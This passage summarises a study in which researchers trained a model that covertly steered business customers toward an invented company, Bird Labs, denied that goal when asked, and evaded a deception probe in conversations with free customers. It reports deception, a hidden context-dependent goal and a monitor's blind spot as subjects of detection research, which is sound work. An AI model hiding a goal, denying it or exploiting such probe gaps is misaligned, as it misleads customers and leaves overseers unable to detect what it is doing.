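Hollinsworth and colleagues tested such a probe on a model they had trained themselves, which steered business customers towards an invented company, Bird Labs, but behaved normally with customers on the free plan. When business customers asked about this goal, the model denied it, and the probe caught 94% of the denials. When free customers asked, the probe caught only 2%, although the weights were the same and the model would still have promoted Bird Labs to the next business customer. The researchers suggest that the model did not "believe" it had the goal while it was talking to free customers. If so, the probe was right about the model's state in that conversation, but using it to decide whether the model had a hidden goal would have given the wrong answer.
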